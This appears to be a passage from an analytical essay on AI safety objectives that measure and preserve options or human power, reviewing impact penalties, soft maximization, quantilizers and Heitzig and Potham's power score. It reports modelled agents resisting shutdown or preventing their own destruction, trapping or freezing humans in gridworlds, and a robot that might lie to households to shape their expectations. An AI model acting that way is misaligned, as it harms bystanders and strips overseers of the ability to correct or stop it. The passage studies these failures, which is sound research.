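In both cases, designers can raise the allowance slowly from a very small value, much as they could lower AUP's λ. But they need to know that a reasonable plan will become optimal well before a catastrophic one. Turner proves a condition under which this holds when utility lies between 0 and 1 and the designers use the scaled penalty. For example, if every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility, then catastrophes need an allowance at least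 three times as large as reasonable plans do. With a large enough allowance, both kinds of agent become ordinary maximizers.

Turner mostly favours the scaled penalty because it tends to delay catastrophic plans for longer, but it works badly when the utility is itself a count of options. Suppose utility is the change in the hub's average and impact is the average size of the change. The two are equal for an action that only adds options, so a gain of g scores g · (1 − 1/allowance) after the penalty. If the allowance is below 1, the agent ignores every gain. If it is above 1, the agent prefers the largest gain available. Opening a third room and resisting shutdown therefore become attractive at the same allowance, because resisting has fifteen times the utility as well as fifteen times the impact.

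A hard limit can separate these actions. With an allowance of 0.1, the agent could open the third room (impact 0.05) but not resist shutdown (impact 0.75). The limit would have to cover the agent's whole plan, because otherwise the agent could make a large change in many small steps. Designers also need to choose a safe starting allowance. Turner warns that there is no special reason to think an allowance of 1 is safe, and suggests starting from the impact of something trivial, such as making one paperclip.

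### Softer maximization

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an agent that only tends to choose actions with higher scores. Their score measures people's power instead of the agent's, but the choice rule would work with any score. The probability of each action is proportional to

2^(k · score),

where k sets how strongly the agent maximizes. They give two reasons for not making k too large. The agent's model of the world may be wrong, and the score will almost certainly leave out some aspects of power, which full maximization could drive to undesirable extremes. A small k has a risk of its own, because the agent will more often take actions that it correctly predicts to be harmful.

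These risks can be hard to balance. In the hub, a soft maximizer that rarely loses options by accident is also much more likely to move to a state whose score it overestimates. Suppose the agent can only wait or enter one of the two rooms. With k = 10, it has a 26 per cent chance of entering a room at each step, and only a 5 per cent chance of still being in the hub after ten steps. With k = 40, the chance of entering a room falls to 0.2 per cent per step, but overestimating one state's score by 0.1 makes the agent 16 times as likely to go there, compared with twice as likely at k = 10.

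Softer choice rules don't remove the preference for keeping options open either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers a choice among three outcomes, two of which form the larger set of options, and assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three in all six possible orders. An agent that follows a similar soft rule picks from the larger set at least 99 per cent of the time in four of the six cases. An agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 always chooses from the larger set in two cases and does so half the time in the other four.

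In Heitzig and Potham's model, an agent that softly maximizes a person's power usually lets the person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. In an earlier version of the paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they cautiously suggest that their objective might be safer than maximizing utility directly. The later paper supports its predictions with theorems about small models and leaves tests of the approach to a companion paper.

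A quantilizer, an idea Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also avoids choosing the single best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks a set of ordinary actions by their estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction. If it picks from the best 100 of 1,000 equally common actions, each action has at most a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, however much the agent overestimates it. This limits the damage from a rare error, but if half of the top 100 actions are harmful, the agent will choose a harmful one half the time. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues object that quantilizing doesn't consistently remove the incentive for side effects.

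### A floor on options with a separate task

Designers could also give the agent an ordinary task and require it to keep its options from falling below a minimum. Heitzig and Potham mention doing this with their own score, for example by requiring that the score never fall below its starting level, but they warn that the agent may then have no permissible plan. In the hub, a minimum at the starting level of 0.75 rules out entering either room, so the agent can't do any task inside one. A minimum of 0.5 would allow it to enter.

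Above the floor, the agent gets no reward for gathering more options, and it can give up the ones it has when its task requires it. But it also has no reason to keep them. With a floor of 0.5, it would enter a room and give up a third of its POWER for the slightest improvement in its task performance. Designers could add a small penalty for losses above the floor, so that the agent gives up options only when doing so improves its performance enough.

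A floor on the average still lets the agent make some goals harder to achieve if it makes others easier. Separate floors for each goal would prevent the agent from sealing the room with the emergency shower, but they would also rule out many more plans. Entering a room makes two-thirds of the goals harder to achieve, so strict floors for every goal would again keep the agent in the hub.

A fixed floor can also lead the agent to interfere with people again. If another person seals one of the rooms, the hub's POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.667. An agent with a floor of 0.75 then has to reopen the room or stop the person from sealing it. If being off counts as zero, any positive floor would also require the agent to resist shutdown. Designers can avoid both problems by measuring the floor against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, as the baseline filter does. The agent then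 has to make up only for losses it causes.

Even a relative floor depends on accurate estimates. An agent searching for the best plan for its task will favour plans that appear to stay just above the floor only because it has overestimated the options they leave. Designers can set the floor higher, but the margin they need depends on how many plans the agent considers. If it compares 1,000 equally good plans, a margin of three standard deviations would not cover even the average error in the plan it chooses.

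## Whose options are counted

Average attainable utility, POWER and the AUP penalty all measure what the agent itself could achieve. People's options affect these scores only when those options depend on the same things as the agent's options. Suppose the workshop robot fits the lathe with a cover that only its gripper can open. The robot's attainable utility for working at the lathe stays at 8.1, so AUP does not penalize the change, but the carpenter who used the lathe every day can no longer use it.

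A reader raised this problem with Turner, pointing out that an agent may preserve its own ability to earn money without letting anyone else earn any. Turner agreed and called this the motivation for corrigibility. If an agent preserves its own options and freely lets people use them to extend their influence, the result should look like preserving people's options. The carpenter, for example, would lose little if the robot always opened the cover on request. Keeping the agent's options open therefore helps people only if the agent lets them direct it, and AUP doesn't ensure this. Even the version that accepted shutdown in the gridworlds did so only at some penalty weights.

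*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* points out that a score calculated for one agent can also leave out the abilities of systems the agent creates.

Designers could measure people's options instead of the AI's. According to the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an AI that empowers people would be so similar to one that empowers itself that the same research would lead to both. But the two would behave very differently whenever one party's gain is another's loss, so it matters how often that happens.

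### Two agents in one maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to a pair of agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They drew goals in pairs, one for each agent. A goal gives a random reward between 0 and 1 to every joint state, meaning every combination of the two agents' positions. For each pair of goals, training had two stages:

1. The human learned the best policy for its goal while the AI moved at random.
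2. The researchers froze the human's policy, and the AI learned the best policy for its own goal in the human's presence.

The human's POWER in a state is the average reward that the human's old policies earn once the AI has learned to pursue its own goals. These policies are usually no longer optimal. The AI's POWER is the average reward from its own policies, which are optimal against the human's fixed policies. The setup assumes that an AI learns so much faster than people do that their policies barely change while it learns.

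If the two agents always have the same goal, they receive the same rewards at the same time, so their POWER is equal in every state. Harris and Suo focused on unrelated goals, where one agent's reward function contains no information about the other's. Although the goals were unrelated, the agents' POWER scores were negatively correlated in a maze with 31 cells, and so 961 joint states. States with high POWER for the AI tended to have low POWER for the human.

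With γ = 0.1, for example, the human had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, although the human was in the same cell both times. The agents could pass through each other in this version, so neither could block the other, but the human's rewards also depended on the AI's position. An AI at a junction can go to more places, and the human had learned its policy while the AI was still moving at random. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood.

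Harris and Suo then barred the agents from occupying the same cell. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER scores under each rule.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the new rule weakened the conflict. Each agent loses POWER when the other stands next to it and blocks its next step, so both have more POWER at a distance. For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in that corridor and the AI was two steps away from blocking the exit. This effect appeared quite abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

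The correlations compare states, so they don't show how often an AI would trap a person while pursuing a goal, and a person who could learn from experience would stay out of the corridor. But the corridor is a clear case of an agent's score rising because someone else has fewer options, and an agent that maximized its own POWER would have a reason to reduce those options.

The experiments are also relevant to Turner's reply. On an earlier three-by-three grid, the agents' POWER scores were negatively correlated until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. The exact figure depends on how the researchers mixed shared and unrelated goals, but the result suggests that an agent's options are good for people only if its goals overlap somewhat with theirs or if people can direct it.

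### Rewarding an agent for what others can do

The most direct remedy is to put other people's prospects into the agent's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did this for an agent that finishes its task before others start theirs. At every step, the agent receives its own reward multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes in state s, it also receives

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s), with the sum over possible value functions V.

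Each V gives the total reward that someone acting later could expect from state s, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right value function. The value functions can belong to several people or describe several things one person might want. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

They tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents must each make a box in a locked factory, and there is only one key. In one version both agents work at the same time, so the first agent receives a share α₂ of the second agent's rewards as they occur. The table shows what each agent earned with α₁ = 1. Every step subtracts a point, so all totals are negative.

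| Weight α₂ on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points any weight above 1/90. In this world, a very small concern for others prevents nearly all the harm. Above a weight of 1, the first agent gives up eight of its own points to save the second agent eight, and the total stays the same.

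Large weights can also lead an agent to make third parties worse off. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses someone's garden. An agent that gives the gardener a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, the agent also spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

The result also depends on how the agent combines different people's prospects. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe several agents who will each want to play with a doll after the first agent has finished. If the reward averages their prospects, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of them. If it uses the worst-off agent's prospects, the first agent leaves the doll as close as possible to whoever is furthest away. If it counts only losses compared with the start, the first agent leaves the doll where it was, since moving it would make things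 worse for one of the others.

Under this reward, the cover on the lathe would count as a loss, because it would lower the carpenter's value function. But designers would need to know roughly what the carpenter wants to do and how well the carpenter can do it, a requirement AUP's designers had hoped to avoid by using random goals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not worked out how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions. They also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, so one person's could dominate the sum.

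Another difficulty is that the agent receives the extra reward only when it finishes. If others' prospects are negative, the agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will finish if it can, provided there is no discounting and every step has its own negative reward.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Empowerment seems to avoid having to find out what people want, since an assistant can increase a person's influence over later states without knowing their goals. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) pointed out that earlier work on such assistants assumed each one helps a single person in isolation, although homes and hospitals contain many people. A later version of the study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens to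 a bystander.

Each test takes place on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards their own goal cell, which moves whenever they reach it. An assistant learns to help the user. One kind of assistant maximizes the user's empowerment, while another infers the user's current goal and helps with that. Neither gets any reward for helping the bystander.

Yang and colleagues measure how much the bystander's actions affect where the bystander is three steps later, and add this up over the episode with discounting. If the total is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random, they say the assistant has disempowered the bystander. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability, and the table gives the percentage in which the total was lower.

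| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates therefore range from 27 to 96 per cent. The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only when they could move boxes from anywhere. The largest difference came from the ability to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and so freezes the bystander. An assistant that maximizes empowerment computes its reward as if the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to freeze the bystander.

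The bystander lost influence in several ways. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on it, or stood in a narrow gap they had made with the boxes. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking the way out because the user had no reason to go there. An assistant acting at random would sometimes move that box, so comparing against it counts a failure to help as disempowerment.

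Under the paper's definition, the percentages include any drop, however small. If a trained assistant had no systematic effect on the bystander, chance alone could produce a drop in about half of the layouts. Most of the rates are therefore weak evidence of harm, and those of 27 and 31 per cent suggest that bystanders often did at least as well as with a random assistant. Chance can't explain the rate of 96 per cent. The layouts are also not a random sample of possible rooms, since the generator accepted only those in which boxes could trap the user at the start.

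Yang and colleagues' estimate of influence may also miss some of the harm. Their definition assumes that the assistant keeps behaving as trained, but their algorithm simulates the next three steps with everyone else moving at random. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has put the boxes, but not what the assistant would do if the bystander tried to get past.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 further layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They weighted the two people equally, but note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize. A designer who wants to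 count several people's options needs a rule for combining them.

### Measuring a person's power in bits

Heitzig and Potham propose such a rule and a new score for each person. They start with goal-attainment capability, a number between 0 and 1. A goal is a set of states, such as all states in which the person is at home. If the person is in one of them, the capability is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the expected capability at the next step, or 0 if nothing more can happen. Capability is therefore the probability that the person will attain the goal, discounted for delay.

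POWER assumes optimal behaviour, but this score uses the robot's model of what people with a given goal would actually do, including their mistakes and their expectations about others. The robot doesn't need to know which goal a person has. Modelling actual behaviour partly answers an objection in the essay *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, that someone who receives a remote control for the universe, but no explanation of its buttons, isn't particularly empowered. As with the lottery ticket, POWER would give that person too high a score. Heitzig and Potham's score stays low until the robot explains what the buttons do. However, the score's accuracy depends on how accurately the robot models people.

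A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with the sum over possible goals g.

C(g) is the capability for goal g, and ζ is an exponent greater than 1. Someone who could attain any of eight goals for certain would have three bits of power.

Suppose a person is in a lift with two buttons. Each state counts as a goal, and there is no discounting. The person is already in the lift, so the capability for that state is 1. If each button leads to its own floor, the capability for each floor is also 1. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, so the person has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

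Now suppose faulty wiring sends the lift to either floor with equal probability, whichever button the person presses. The person can still reach both floors, but the capability for each is only 1/2. The sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, and the person's power falls to log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits.

The table adds a lift with four floors, in which each button leads at random to one of two floors that no other button reaches. It also shows why the exponent must be greater than 1.

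| Lift | Power with exponent 1 | Power with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each button leads to its own floor | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Both buttons lead at random to the same two floors | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| Each button leads at random to two floors of its own | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |

Heitzig and Potham require that power increase when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, and they prove that this rules out exponents of 1 or less. With an exponent of 1, a choice between two coin tosses would be worth as much as a choice between two certain outcomes. The logarithm follows from another requirement, that a person's power in two independent situations should add up. For capability itself, they chose the simplest formula that met their conditions.

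They prefer an exponent of 2 for symmetry. Suppose a person faces k possible outcomes, and only these count as goals. If the person can choose freely among them, the score is log₂ k. If chance alone decides and all outcomes are equally likely, the score is −log₂ k only when the exponent is 2.

The choice of goals is still a problem. If every state is a goal, a lift that serves 20 identical empty floors gives a person more power than one that serves a hospital and a school. Seven painted parking spots scored higher than a loading bay and a paint shop for the same reason. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the score, or allow manipulation, if some goals appear in many more versions than others.

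### Adding up people and moments

To combine everyone's power in a given state, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with the sum over people.

The setting ξ, which must be positive, determines how strongly the total favours people with little power. The table shows three ways of dividing four bits between two people, with ξ = 1.

| Individual power | Combined power P |
|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1 |
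| 3 bits and 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | −0.09 |

The formula also limits trade-offs. If two people have one bit each, taking one person's only bit lowers the total no matter how much power the other person gains. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains for seven others can't make up for such a loss. An assistant that followed this rule could not use the benefit to its user to justify taking away a bystander's last choice. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

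The formula assumes a fixed group of people. Each new person adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers P. When a third person joins a group of two and all three have two bits each, P falls from 1 to 0.42. A robot that applied the formula to a changing population would therefore have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, as well as disputes about who counts as human, but don't resolve them.

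The robot also has to consider the future. Its long-term score for a state is

L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵗ · 2^(−ηP(t)))^ρ ], with the sum over time steps t, starting at 0.

P(t) is the combined power at step t, and γ here is the robot's own discount factor. A larger η gives more weight to times when people have little power, and a larger ρ makes the robot more averse to uncertainty about the future. The robot softly maximizes L, using the choice rule described earlier.

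### Menus, confirmations and pauses

Heitzig and Potham prove four results about how such a robot would behave in small models.

The first concerns how many options the robot should offer. People choose the wrong item more often when the menu is long. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other single item. With an exponent of 2, the person's power depends on the length of the menu as follows.

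| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits |

The best menu has 19 items. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many items as possible, whereas this robot stops before the menu becomes overwhelming. But with 19 items, the person still gets the wrong one almost half the time. Designers who want fewer mistakes could raise the exponent. With an exponent of 3, the best menu has nine or ten items.

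The robot also asks for confirmation before it carries out an order, because the person may have given the order by mistake. In the model, the person wants either A or B and makes an error one time in ten, both when ordering and when confirming. If the person fails to confirm, the process starts again. With γ = 0.99, asking once is best. It gives the person a capability of 0.964 for each goal, compared with 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately and 0.958 if it asks twice. If errors become very common, the robot asks less often, because people then often fail to confirm correct orders.

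In the third model, the robot makes binding commitments about its future behaviour. A person can plan better after learning what the robot will do, so announcing a policy and sticking to it never lowers the person's power and usually raises it. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person and a robot that fully maximizes its score.

The fourth result, mentioned earlier, is that the robot usually allows a pause but prevents its own destruction. A working pause button gives the person an extra choice, worth one bit. The robot therefore leaves the button working unless it expects too many pauses or its help is too valuable.

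Under Heitzig and Potham's definitions, with ξ, η and ρ set to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot whose help adds three bits to a person's power keeps its pause button working only if it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one step in seven. If its help adds ten bits, the limit is about one step in 1,000. Their simulation gives a much higher limit for ten bits, about one step in 11, but their proof raises the person's power to an exponent, whereas the definition of L raises 2 to a multiple of that power. Under the definition as stated, people would find it hard to pause a robot they depended on heavily.

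Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could reduce such dependence by making the robot assume that it may break down at any step. The robot would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

### Predictions without proofs

The four results concern a robot and a single person, so they don't test the rule for aggregating across people. For larger groups, Heitzig and Potham offer hypotheses without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, to divide resources fairly evenly, and to withhold dangerous tools from people who would probably hurt themselves or others.

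Heitzig and Potham also name two risks. One is that the robot might manipulate what people expect of each other. During a drought, for example, each household might save water only if it believes its neighbours are doing so. A robot could increase everyone's long-term power by falsely telling each household that the others were already saving. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for differences between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts.

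The other risk is that the robot gains power inadvertently. If it does research to help people and publishes everything it finds, it may still be the only one able to understand some of the results. Its abilities would then grow faster than people's, even though their power was also increasing. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this would be a problem if people didn't lose power. The score has no term for the robot's own power, so the widening gap would not change the score unless it began to reduce what people could do.

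They call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail, including its model of the world and its list of goals. Errors in either could make the robot overestimate people's power. Their companion paper, which is also meant to show how to estimate the scores in large environments, doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026.
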